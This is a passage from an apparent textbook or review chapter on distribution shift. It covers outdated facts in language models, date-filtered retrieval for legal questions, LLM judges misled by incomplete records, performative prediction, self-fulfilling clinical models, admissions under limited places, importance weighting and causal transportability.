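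*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) cites a less direct example from medicine, a study by Vladika and colleagues of medical questions on which newer evidence had changed the verdict. The study's eight models did much worse when the correct answer was the latest verdict, and often gave the older one. The explanation offered was that training text contains so much older literature.

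Other results fit the conjecture less well. Most wrong answers about Norwegian law are not old values, though they should be if models mainly repeated old text. For Medicaid, Feng tested whether a model that gives one state's limit correctly tends to give the same limit for other states. He found no significant effect in either model, but only 35 states had a value of their own, so the test could easily have missed an effect. Perhaps models recall some numbers too poorly to reproduce even an outdated value. Opus 5.5 got 71% of the percentages in Norwegian law right but only 33% of the amounts in kroner.

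### Stating the date

An ambiguous question needs the missing date, place or definition, but adding it does not guarantee a correct answer. The Medicaid and Norwegian questions already stated the date and the place, and the models still got many of them wrong. Writing "as of July 2025" specifies which value the person wants, but it cannot supply a value that the model never learned or did not connect with that date.

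Van Adrichem and colleagues tested how much stating the date changes a language model's output. They told a small OLMo2 model "The current year is", followed by each year from 1900 to 2250 in turn. After training with instructions of this kind, the model named the stated year in 94.6% of cases when asked for the current year, but its choice of verb tense implied that year in only 1.7%. The implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030, whatever year they stated. Of the other models they tested in this way, Qwen3.5-27B matched its verb tense to the stated year most often, but did so in only 53.3% of cases, even though it always named the stated year.

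The experiment shows that a model can repeat the year it was given and still use language as though it were another year, so asking a model for today's date is a poor test of whether the rest of its answer is up to date. It does not show that a model told the correct year will give outdated facts, because most of the years tested are far from anything a user would enter, and the experiment tested verb tense rather than knowledge of facts such as who is prime minister.

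### Supplying the right version

A model can also receive relevant documents along with the question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Prior and colleagues tested this on German law with 312 questions. A language model drafted 697 questions, and legal experts accepted fewer than half. For 115 of the questions in the test, the law changed after the tested models' cutoffs. In one, a tenant emails an objection to an eviction in February 2025. The objection is valid because, since 1 January 2025, the law has no longer required a handwritten signature.

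The other 197 questions need an older version of the law. In one, a police officer in March 2017 orders a blood test from a suspected drunk driver without asking an available judge for approval. This was unlawful then, but a change to the law that August would have allowed it. A model with perfect knowledge of today's law still gets this question wrong if it applies that law.

The dated-document system first extracts the date from the question and discards every version of a provision that was not in force on that date. The language model then identifies the relevant statute, and a search finds the passages in that statute closest in meaning to the question. The table gives the share of answers to questions about a single provision that had a fully correct outcome.

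| Question and model | No documents | Web search | Dated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law changed after cutoff, ChatGPT-5.1 | 40.0% | 47.0% | 83.5% |
| Law changed after cutoff, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24.3% | 63.5% | 87.0% |
| Older law applies, ChatGPT-5.2 | 49.6% | 46.9% | 72.6% |
| Older law applies, Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.4% | 63.7% | 78.8% |
| Older law applies, DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 39.8% | 50.4% |

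The scores in the first column are lower than they would be for a user who simply asked, because the instructions told the models to rely only on the legal texts provided and to decline if they had too little information, and no texts were provided. Opus 4.5 declined 25 of 113 questions. Leaving these out raises its score to about 45%, still far below 78.8%. On the other hand, many questions have only two possible outcomes, so a guess is often right. For the questions about recent changes, neither model gave a fully correct legal argument without documents, while about half of their arguments were fully correct with dated documents.

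Web search was less reliable, especially for older law. When Prior and colleagues split those questions at October 2014, scores with web search were 0.20 to 0.24 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) for the more recent ones. A likely reason is that a search engine tends to find the current version of a statute. Scores with dated documents showed no comparable gap.

The date filter seems to matter more than the search method. A second system, which let the model pick provisions from a table of contents, did about as well on the recent changes. Prior and colleagues report that accuracy fell substantially on a subset of questions when they removed the filter, but they give no figure. The filter works only if the question contains the relevant date. Someone who asks "Can I object by email?" may not realise that the answer depends on when they received the notice.

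### When documents make the answer worse

Without a filter, a search can return the old version of a fact as readily as the new one. *StaleBench* (2026) illustrates this with a program that stores "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and later "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". Both sentences are about equally similar to the question of which team the cyclist rides for now. On real facts that had changed over time, similarity search returned the outdated version 53.0% of the time. Sorting the results by date puts the new sentence first, but the model may still receive the old one along with it.

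If a model always followed the document it received, it would be right about such facts at most 47% of the time. Retrieval would then lower its accuracy on any group of facts that it answered better than that from memory. Retrieval can also harm models that do not always follow the document. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), as summarised in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) by Shah, Kakade and Patel, found that outdated documents can overturn answers that a model had right, and that explicitly stating when the old evidence stopped applying helps larger models.

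Shah and colleagues studied how language models that check other models' answers behave when that statement is missing from an otherwise useful record. They wrote answers that cited 48 technical standards for the internet, each of which had been replaced by a newer one. The checking models saw the titles, dates and summaries of both the old and new standards, but no sentence that mentioned the replacement. In some conditions they also saw a line from a record of which standards were still in force.

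With a correct record, the models caught nearly every outdated citation, as a simple lookup would have. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force.

| Outdated citations caught, out of 24 | Documents only | Documents and incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
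| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The same documents were available in both columns, so the extra line must have caused the drop. Rewording the line as "no replacement recorded" did not help, although that was literally true. When warned that the record was incomplete, the first three models recovered most of the catches they had lost, but they also raised more false alarms about standards that a newer document had amended but not replaced.

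Those false alarms suggest caution about the high scores in the first column too. Without a record, the models wrongly reported a replacement only when the old and new documents had nearly identical titles, so they may have been treating similar titles as evidence of replacement. That works well for internet standards, where the replacement often keeps the old title, but it would work less well for a law that replaces several older ones under a new name.

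## When acting on a prediction changes what it predicts

Some predictions affect the outcome they concern. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. A hospital that responds quickly to a warning may prevent the predicted illness. In both cases, the conditions change because somebody acted on the prediction, even if the population and the way of measuring stay the same.

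### The Lucas critique

Economists met this problem before machine learning researchers did. Prices and wages tend to rise faster in booms than in slumps. From the 1950s, large statistical models of the economy treated this as a lasting trade-off: a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that the models could not support this conclusion, however well they forecast.

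The models had the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, eₜ),

where y is the state of the economy, x is government policy, e is a random shock and θ is a set of fixed numbers estimated from past data. To compare two policies, economists entered different values of x and left θ alone. But θ reflects how people decide what to buy, make and charge, and these decisions depend on what they expect. If a new policy changes their expectations, it changes θ as well.

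Suppose firms mistake a general price rise for extra demand for their own goods, so output rises 0.5% above normal for each percentage point by which inflation exceeds what they expect. If firms have always expected 2% inflation, past data will show 0.5% more output for each extra point of inflation. A government that used this data would expect 2% more output from raising inflation permanently to 6%. It might get this at first, but output would return to normal once firms expected 6%. The relation in the data was real, but it held only while firms expected 2%.

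Lucas accepted that the models forecast well over short periods. He pointed out that forecasters ignored data from before 1947, often re-estimated their equations, and adjusted an equation's constant when its recent errors all had the same sign. These habits keep forecasts accurate while θ drifts, but they don't help predict how θ will change under an untried policy. He concluded that simulations with such models could provide no useful information about the effects of alternative policies. This seems too strong, because his argument shows that θ can change but not by how much. If people hardly notice a policy change, the old estimates may remain nearly right.

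### Retraining a model on its own effects

Machine-learning developers also re-estimate a model when its errors grow. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, examine what happens when the model itself causes the change. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Here θ stands for the model's own parameters, and D(θ) is the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from using that model. The expected error in use, called the performative risk, is

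PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z = (X, Y) drawn from D(θ).

Changing θ changes both the predictions and the cases on which they are judged.

Suppose a website publishes an estimate θ of the price of a second-hand textbook, and sellers partly follow it, so that the average price is 10 + 0.5θ. With squared error as the loss, retraining sets the next estimate to the latest average price. Starting from 0, the next estimates are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75. Each round halves the distance to 20, where the estimate equals the average price. If the coefficient were 1.2, the estimates would be 10, 22 and 36.4 and would grow without limit. If it were −1.2, they would be 10, −2, 12.4 and −4.88, swinging further each time.

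Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let ε measure how strongly the distribution responds to the model, so that changing the parameters by a distance r moves D(θ) by at most ε · r. (They measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one must shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.) Let β limit how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change, and let γ be the least curvature of the loss in the parameters. Repeated retraining then converges to a single model if

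ε < γ / β.

For the textbook, β and γ are equal and ε is 0.5, so the condition holds. If ε is larger than γ/β, retraining may still converge, but in some cases it does not.

The theorem also assumes that using the same model at two different times produces the same distribution. If sellers gradually learn to ignore the website, D itself changes and the guarantee no longer applies. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that most earlier convergence results assume a limit on the response, such as ε, and that retraining can quickly become unstable when the distribution jumps. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below ½ and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

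A model is stable if retraining it on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. It is optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. The textbook estimate of 20 is both, provided the spread of prices around their average stays the same, but stable and optimal models can differ. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, which can be recast as an example about loans. Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of borrowers, and on ordinary terms 70% of one group and 30% of the other would repay. The bank gives better terms to people it predicts are more likely to repay, so each percentage point that a prediction is above or below 50% raises or lowers the true repayment rate by 0.2 points.

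| Model | Predicted repayment | Actual repayment | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.183 |

The optimal model has lower error even though its predictions are exaggerated. The exaggeration leads more people in the first group to repay and more in the second to default, which makes individual borrowers easier to predict. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that an optimal model need not be the best predictor for the distribution it creates. Half of all borrowers repay under either model, so the lower error does not benefit them as a group. A bank that cares about repayment would need to include it in its objective, because neither stability nor optimality measures it.

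### Alerts that prevent what they predict

In medicine, patients' outcomes matter more than a model's accuracy, and acting on predictions can improve outcomes while lowering measured accuracy. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop a complication without extra treatment. If the alerts lead to a treatment that halves the risk, only 20 develop it, and the share of alerts counted as correct falls from 40% to 20%.

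van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe the opposite case. A hospital gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and then treats only patients with a good outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients it was helping. They die sooner, as the model predicted. The case is hypothetical, though doctors do use a prognostic score in small cell lung cancer to avoid treating patients with a poor outlook too aggressively.

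Suppose half of 1,000 patients have slow-growing tumours and a 60% chance of surviving six months, with or without radiotherapy. The other half have a 40% chance with radiotherapy and a 20% chance without it.

| Invented example | Complications or deaths before | Complications or deaths after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert that leads to treatment | 85 | 65 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
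| Score that withholds radiotherapy | 500 | 600 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would drop the alert and keep the score. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises once it guides treatment. In their simulations, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUROC by more than 0.1, even when treatment effects were not extreme. The danger is therefore realistic, but the simulations do not show how common it is.

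The meaning of a change in AUROC depends on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now. For a model that divides patients into two groups, van Amsterdam and colleagues work out the possibilities:

| Who receives treatment now | Who received it before | If the AUROC falls | If the AUROC rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
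| Low-risk patients | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Low-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |

In the second row, low-risk patients lose a treatment they used to receive. If that treatment was the reason for their low risk, as with the pneumonia patients who had asthma, their outcomes get worse and the two groups become harder to tell apart. The table assumes that the mix of patients stays the same and that nothing else affects the outcome. In practice, AUROC can also fall because the model transfers badly, so the table can help interpret a change in AUROC but can't establish its cause.

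Calibration can mislead in a similar way. For patients with findings x, a change of policy alters the frequency of the outcome by

(π_new(x) − π_old(x)) · (P(Y₁ = 1 | x) − P(Y₀ = 1 | x)),

where π is 1 if the policy treats them and 0 if it does not, and Y₁ and Y₀ are the outcomes with and without treatment. If the model is calibrated both before and after deployment, this product must be zero. Either these patients get the same treatment as before, or the treatment does not affect the predicted outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. That goes too far if other outcomes matter. Stopping radiotherapy for slow-growing tumours would leave survival at 60% and the model calibrated for those patients, but it would spare them the side effects.

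Retraining can undo a useful alert. In the first example, records collected after deployment show a 20% risk for the flagged patients. If the hospital sends alerts only above 30%, the retrained model no longer flags these patients, the extra treatment stops, and their risk returns to 40%. The next retraining brings the alert back. To avoid this cycle, the model has to predict the risk without the extra treatment, but the new records don't show what that risk would have been for patients who received it.

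Validation studies have the same problem. Measuring how well an alarm predicts complications requires knowing what would have happened without the alarm. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents a complication, it would be counted as a false alarm. To avoid this, researchers can hide the scores from clinicians, as in the Mass General Brigham study of the Epic Sepsis Model, or exclude patients whose care the alerts could have affected.

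The exclusion has to cover every patient whose clinicians could see the alerts, not only those treated because of them. Suppose the model flags 100 patients. Doctors agree with the alert for 50 of them, whose untreated risk is 60%, and treat them. They disagree for the other 50, whose untreated risk is 20%. Removing only the treated patients would leave a group in which 20% of alerts are correct, but if nobody had been treated, 40% of the 100 alerts would have been correct. Excluding whole wards or periods avoids this bias, provided that the remaining patients are similar to those left out. The result then estimates how well the model predicts under the old care, not whether the alerts help anyone.

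### Limited places in New York schools

An outcome can also depend on what other people do. If a school has ten places and admits the applicants with the highest marks, a student ranked tenth gets in. If another student with higher marks applies, the first student is rejected, even though the school has not changed its rule. A prediction tool can contribute to this by encouraging more students to apply to a school that used to be easy to get into.

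In *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, Dong, Garg and Dean (2026) studied how changes in the applicants affect predictions, using data from New York City's high schools. The data cover 199 programmes, with 107,128 applications from 58,500 students in 2021 and 104,501 applications from 57,331 students in 2022. Because schools can change their rules from year to year, the researchers used a simulator that applies the 2022 rules to any group of applicants. It reproduced 98.79% of the real decisions in 2022 and 91.47% in 2021, when some programmes had different rules.

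Two numbers describe how an admission rule responds to a new applicant. Instability is the largest number of existing applicants whose result can change when one more person applies. Variability is the number of different admitted students whom a newcomer could displace, depending on who the newcomer is. A school that ranks everyone by one mark has a variability of 1, because only the lowest-ranked admitted student can be displaced. If it fills half its places by English marks and half by maths marks, a newcomer who is strong in English displaces one student and a newcomer who is strong in maths displaces another, so the variability is 2.

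All the New York rules in the study have an instability of 1. Their variability equals the number of separate rankings they use:

| Type of programme | Programmes | Variability |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking | 75 | 1 |
| One ranking, plus places under a diversity initiative | 20 | 2 |
| Separate rankings for low, medium and high grades | 99 | 3 |
| Separate rankings by grades, plus diversity places | 5 | 6 |

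Instability can be higher when a school wants a balanced group. For example, a music programme may want equal numbers of violinists and cellists but have too few cellists. If another cellist applies, the programme may admit them and reverse three earlier decisions, accepting a violinist it had rejected and turning away two bassists it had admitted.

A model that scores each applicant separately and admits everyone above a fixed score cannot represent any rule with limited places. If it instead ranks the applicants and admits from the top until the places are filled, it can represent a single ranking, but no rule with a variability or instability above 1. Dong and colleagues prove both statements, which hold no matter how much data the model has.

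They trained a separate logistic regression for each programme and rule on the 2021 applicants. They applied every type of rule to every programme so that popular programmes would not distort the comparison. They then tested the models on mixtures of 2021 and 2022 applicants, increasing the share from 2022 in steps of 10%, and averaged the results over ten random draws of each mixture.

Accuracy barely fell for rules with one ranking. It fell more for rules with greater variability, though there was little difference between 3 and 6. An artificial rule with an instability of 5 did worse still, while artificial rules without limited places held steady. Accuracy also fell for the 2021 applicants in the mixtures, whose applications the models had seen in training. Under an ordinary covariate shift, the error on these students would have stayed the same, but here their competitors and some of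 the correct answers had changed.

On artificial data, rules with higher variability or instability still lost accuracy even when both groups of applicants came from the same distribution. Because applicants competed for the same places, their results depended on each other even though the applicants themselves were independent.

These results probably understate the difficulty of real admissions. The simulated schools followed known rules, and the researchers gave each model the features that its rule used. Essays, auditions and policy changes would make prediction harder. Even for some one-ranking programmes, the models did badly when they used a fixed score instead of a ranking, because more than half the students were in the top grade tier in 2022.

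New York's own tool, introduced for the 2024–2025 applications, avoids much of this by simulating the schools' rules and showing students a low, medium or high chance of admission. The simulation still depends on an assumption about who will apply. The study shows that predictions are sensitive to who applies, but it did not test whether, or how much, students change their applications in response to such a tool.

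### What an experiment can establish

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that accurate predictions do not show that using them to allocate opportunities will improve outcomes. Outcomes also depend on the policy for turning predictions into decisions and on how people respond to it. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is weak evidence that the policy improved them, because other things may have changed at the same time, such as treatments and patients in medicine.

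Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, which gives some caregivers access to the model at random and compares the average outcomes of their patients with those of the others. Randomising caregivers instead of patients has the advantage that nobody has to forget what the model has taught them when they treat the next patient. The trial estimates

E[Y | do(access)] − E[Y | do(no access)].

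For the alert that halves the risk, this is 6.5% − 8.5%, or two percentage points fewer complications. The trial shows a benefit even though the AUROC has fallen. But it needs many patients. With 1,000 in each group, the standard error is about 1.2 points, so the trial could easily miss a real benefit of this size. Patients of the same caregiver often have similar outcomes, which raises the number needed further.

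The estimate is also a conditional truth, because it applies to one model, one alarm threshold and the treatments available during the trial. In Perdomo and colleagues' notation, the trial samples D(θ) for one value of θ, and retraining the model changes θ. A trial of access does not reveal which patients benefit from treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict outcomes under each treatment. Such a model would have predicted that radiotherapy helps patients with fast-growing tumours, but building it requires evidence about patients who did not receive radiotherapy. A hospital that has always treated everyone does not have that evidence.

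Randomising individual decisions can supply some of this evidence. A bank normally learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) brings this gap into the theory of performative prediction. The bank could approve a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject. It would lose money on some of them but find out whether its rejections were right. Randomly withholding effective medical treatment is usually ruled out on ethical grounds, as it was in the pneumonia project, but randomising access to the alerts is easier to justify when nobody knows whether they help.

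Competition for places limits what even a well-run trial can show. Suppose 1,000 students apply for 100 places, and 50 random students receive a tool that helps them prepare better applications. Without it, about 5 of them would get in. With it, 15 do, and 10 other students lose their places. The admission rate is 30% among students with the tool and 9% among the rest, so the trial finds a large benefit. If all 1,000 students then receive the tool, the school still admits 100. To measure the effect of giving everyone the tool, a trial would have to give it to every student in some school districts and to nobody in others, which leaves far fewer units to compare because there are far fewer districts than students.

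## Correcting a result for new conditions

Few hospitals or school districts can run their own trial before using a result from somewhere else. A cheaper option is to adjust the result for known differences between the two settings, for example by weighting older patients' results more heavily if the new hospital has a larger share of them. The adjustment can be exactly right, but only if something else is the same in both settings, and data from the original setting cannot show whether it is.

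### Weighting the cases

Under covariate shift, source data supply the right average loss r(x) for each set of inputs x, but in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting, which the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed in 2000, corrects the proportions by multiplying each source case by

w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x).

The source frequencies then cancel out:

Σ P_source(x) · w(x) · r(x) = Σ P_target(x) · r(x).

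In an earlier example, a model's error rose from 7.5% to 20% when the share of patients in group B rose from 10% to 60%. Weighting individual cases gives the same 20%. Developers might test the model on 1,000 source patients, 900 from group A and 100 from B. Each patient in A then gets a weight of 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44, and each patient in B gets 0.6/0.1 = 6. With these weights, the model's 45 errors in A count as 20 and its 30 errors in B count as 180, so the weighted error is 200/1,000, or 20%.

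The price is a loss of precision, because 100 patients now determine most of the result. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (900 · 0.44² + 100 · 6²) ≈ 265.

The 1,000 weighted cases are roughly equivalent to 265 cases from the target. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients belonged to B, each would have a weight of 60 and the effective sample size would be about 28. With a single patient from B, it would be less than 3. With no patients from B, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero, and there would be no outcomes to weight.

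With dozens of features, there are too many combinations to count how often each one occurs. Developers can instead train a classifier to tell source cases from target cases, then weight each source case by the classifier's odds that it came from the target. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of both and gives a case an 80% chance of coming from the target, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

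Weights can also change what a model learns. A straight line fitted to a curved relation cannot be accurate everywhere, and weighting makes it fit best where most of the target cases lie. A model flexible enough to learn the right prediction for every x doesn't need weights, at least with plenty of data, and they may only make its predictions noisier.

The correction has two requirements. First, the relation between input and outcome must be the same in the source and the target. Sending the pneumonia patients home would change that relation without changing their findings, so every weight would be 1 and the corrected death rate would equal the old one. Second, the source must contain cases like those in the target. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a review for economists, describes an easy way to violate this requirement by accident. Researchers looking for posts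 about inflation often label only posts that contain certain keywords, then use a language model to classify the entire collection. Posts without the keywords had no chance of being labeled, and the model may well make different mistakes on them.

### From one climate to another

Courts and planners want to know how much climate change has raised the risk of particular disasters. *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution* (Chou, Zeger and Huynh, 2025) examines how well machine learning can answer this for Californian wildfires. A model is trained on records from 2003 to 2020 to predict whether a fire will grow by more than 10,000 acres in a day. It then makes a second prediction for the same day, using simulated conditions for a pre-industrial climate. Comparing the two predictions gives a risk ratio.

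Estimates of how climate change affected the risk of extreme fire growth on a single day depended heavily on the choice of model. Six models had similar AUROCs, between 0.86 and 0.89, but on two thirds of the days with extreme growth, some implied that climate change had raised the risk and others that it had lowered it. Estimates for all days together varied less, with the highest risk ratio 1.18 times the lowest. Chou and colleagues warn that each side in a lawsuit over one fire could pick a model that supports its case.

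The models also had to predict for days unlike those in their training data. Chou and colleagues measured this difference by how well a classifier could tell two climates apart, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 2 (perfectly). The distance from the present was 0.41 for the pre-industrial climate and 1.38 for a worst-case climate at the end of this century. By the usual formula, the classifier was right about 60% of the time for the pre-industrial climate and 84% for the future one. Even in the existing records, the models' average calibration error was 35 times as large at the highest temperatures as at the lowest, which was a reason to doubt their predictions for a hotter climate.

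Possible corrections were tested on simulated fires whose true probabilities were known. Prediction-powered inference takes the average of a model's predictions and adds the average of its errors (truth minus prediction) on cases with known outcomes. The weighted version gives more weight to errors on days that would be more typical of the other climate.

| Method | Pre-industrial: intervals containing the true value | Pre-industrial: median error | End of century: intervals containing the true value | End of century: median error |
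|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone | 25% | −0.157 | 31% | −0.160 |
| Unweighted correction | 2% | −0.042 | 11% | 0.042 |
| Weighted correction | 68% | −0.013 | 60% | 0.016 |

The errors are in the logarithm of the risk ratio, so −0.157 means the ratio was off by about 15%, and −0.013 by about 1%. Weighting clearly helped, but the intervals still missed the true value in a third or more of the simulations, when such intervals should normally miss it 5% of the time. The middle half of the errors also covered a range about five times as wide for the end-of-century climate as for the pre-industrial one. This wider spread is expected, because few days on record resemble a typical day in a much hotter California, which makes the effective sample size small.

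Chou and colleagues estimate from the real data that human-caused climate change accounts for 17.5% of the present risk of extreme fire growth, with a 95% interval of 9.7% to 27.0%. Judging by the simulations, the true uncertainty is probably larger. Weighting also requires that a day with the same recorded conditions carries the same risk in either climate. This would not hold if decades of heat had changed the vegetation in ways the records do not capture, and reweighting days from 2003 to 2020 would not reveal the problem.

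### Two ways to carry over a measurement

Economists increasingly use models to measure things such as poverty from phone records or crop burning from satellite images. Checking these measurements on the ground is expensive, so the checks often come from one region and the measurements from another. Dell and Rambachan distinguish two assumptions that could justify applying checks from one region to another. Let M be whether a field was burned and M̂ the model's measurement of M.

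- Outcome stability: P(M | M̂) is the same in both regions.
- Measurement stability: P(M̂ | M) is the same in both regions.

Outcome stability resembles covariate shift, with the model's measurement as the input, while measurement stability resembles label shift. The choice between these two assumptions matters. In an invented example, surveyors visit 1,000 fields in the first region.

| | Model reports burning | Model reports no burning |
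|---|---|---|
| Burned | 160 | 40 |
| Not burned | 80 | 720 |

In the second region, the model reports burning in 38% of fields, and nobody has visited any of them. Under outcome stability, 160/240 of the reported fields burned and 40/760 of the others, so the burned share is

0.38 · 0.667 + 0.62 · 0.053 ≈ 29%.

Under measurement stability, the model detects 80% of burned fields and wrongly reports 10% of unburned ones as burned. If θ is the burned share, the 38% of fields reported as burned must satisfy 0.38 = 0.80 · θ + 0.10 · (1 − θ), which gives θ = 40%. The same data give an estimate of 29% or 40%, depending on which half of the table one assumes still holds in the new region.

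Dell and Rambachan suggest asking how the measurement comes about. Burning produces the smoke that the satellite detects, so measurement stability is plausible here unless the sensor, image resolution or model has changed. Outcome stability may better fit a poverty score built to forecast income from phone use. The usual benchmarks can't show which of the two relations has changed, because they measure only how much accuracy falls between regions.

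The data can sometimes show that the assumption of measurement stability is false. If the model reported burning in only 6% of fields, the formula based on that assumption would give a burned share of about −6%, which is impossible. The formula based on outcome stability always gives a share between 5% and 67% in this example, so an impossible result can never show that its assumption is false.

When there are no checks from any region, several models can measure the same thing. If at least three models are better than chance and make their errors independently, their pattern of agreement is enough to work out how often each is wrong. This method assumes independence instead of stability, but Dell and Rambachan cite direct evidence against independence. In those studies, leading language models failed on the same items, and the more capable models shared more of their errors.

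### What has to be measured again

Whether to reweight, and by what, depends on how the difference between two settings arose. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of this for causal effects, which they call transportability. In *External Validity* (2015), they ask when the effect found by an experiment in one population also holds in another where only observation is possible. They start with a diagram that has an arrow from each cause to its effects. They then add a marker S pointing to every variable whose mechanism (the way its causes determine it) may differ between the populations.

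Suppose a trial of an alarm system finds that giving clinicians access to the alerts prevents complications in one in a hundred patients under 65 and five in a hundred older ones. In the trial hospital, 75% of patients are under 65, so the average benefit is 0.75 · 1 + 0.25 · 5 = 2 percentage points. A second hospital has the opposite mix. If the marker points only to age, the simplest transport formula applies:

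P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z), summed over all z.

Here x is access to the alerts, y is the outcome, z is the age group, and the asterisk denotes the second hospital. The first factor comes from the trial. Only the second factor has to be measured again, and a list of patients' ages at the second hospital is enough. The expected benefit there is 0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 5 = 4 points.

So far this is importance weighting applied to an experiment, but the diagram is more useful when reweighting would be a mistake. Suppose neither hospital's records include age, but both include hearing loss, which is more common in older patients. The second hospital tests everyone's hearing and so records more hearing loss, though its patients are no older. The marker then points to recorded hearing loss, which has no influence on complications. The benefit is still 2 points, but weighting the trial by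 hearing loss would give a higher estimate. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) includes diagrams of both situations. The data could look alike, since in each case a feature related to the benefit is more common in the second hospital.

A third diagram has the marker on something that the treatment affects, such as whether a nurse responds promptly to an alert. The formula is then

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z | x),

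where z is now the response. If 10% of patients have a complication after a slow response and 5% after a prompt one, a hospital where nurses respond promptly to 60% of alerts can expect a rate of 7%, and one where they manage 30% can expect 8.5%. The second hospital has to find out how promptly its nurses respond, but it need not repeat the trial. This works only if nothing unrecorded affects both the response and the outcome. If nurses hurry to the sickest patients, the formula is wrong.

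*The Do-Calculus Revisited* gives a general criterion for transportability. An effect is transportable if the rules of the do-calculus, an algebra for expressions with do, can rewrite it so that S appears only in terms without a do. The differences between the populations, which S marks, can then be learned by observing the target, without an experiment there. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) adds a graphical test for arbitrary diagrams.

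For the pneumonia patients with asthma, the marker would point to treatment, and the diagram would show that their death rate at home is missing, but not what it is. The method also depends on whoever draws the diagram. Leaving out a marker means assuming that a mechanism is the same in both places, and the data usually cannot confirm this. If the marker points to the outcome itself, perhaps because treatment is less effective at the new hospital, the old trial cannot replace evidence from that hospital.

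### Relations that hold in every source

Where nobody knows enough to draw a diagram, data from several sources may show which relations are stable. Invariant causal prediction, introduced by Jonas Peters and colleagues in 2016, tests every set of features to see whether the outcome depends on them in the same way in every source. It then keeps the features common to all the sets that pass. The method relies on the idea that an outcome's direct causes, taken together, should determine it in the same way wherever the mechanism is the same. With 20 features there are already about a million sets to test. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues point out that the search quickly becomes too large and that the tests often need strong assumptions about the distributions.

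Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, avoids the search. It trains one model on all the sources but adds a penalty if the model could do better in any one source by rescaling its output. In its practical form, it minimises

Σ (R_e + λ · g_e²), summed over the sources e,

where R_e is the model's error in source e, g_e is the slope of that error as the output is scaled up or down, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

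In Colored MNIST, a model trained on the pooled images learns to treat colour as 85% reliable, which is 5 points too high for one training set and 5 points too low for the other. These errors cancel when the sets are pooled, but the penalty squares each set's slope separately, so both errors count. The digit's shape is equally reliable in both sets, so a model that relies on shape incurs no penalty. With a large λ, training therefore favours shape even though colour predicts better.

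If colour had matched the label for 85% of the digits in each set, its penalty would also have been zero, and the method would not have favoured shape. The sources must therefore differ from each other in the same way that the target will differ from them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, prove that a model generalises optimally if it relies only on the features that determine the label, has the lowest possible error in the source, and encounters only such features in the target as also occurred in the source. So even a perfectly invariant model needs the source and target to overlap, as weighting does.

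*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) predicted the activity of one gene from that of other genes after an experiment had altered one of the predictors. When the altered gene was not a cause of the target gene's activity, a model restricted to invariant predictors made less severe mistakes than one trained on the pooled data.

### Ordinary training is hard to beat

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a shared test for methods meant to work in unseen settings, with seven image collections and nine algorithms. When carefully implemented, ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the pooled sources, did as well as the best special methods.

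Part of the explanation was how researchers had been choosing their models. Methods like IRM have settings, such as λ, that developers must choose. According to Zhang and colleagues, DomainBed showed that most of the special methods' gains on Colored MNIST disappeared when developers could not use the test set to choose these settings. Having labelled cases from the target makes the problem easier, so the earlier comparisons had been unfair to ordinary training.

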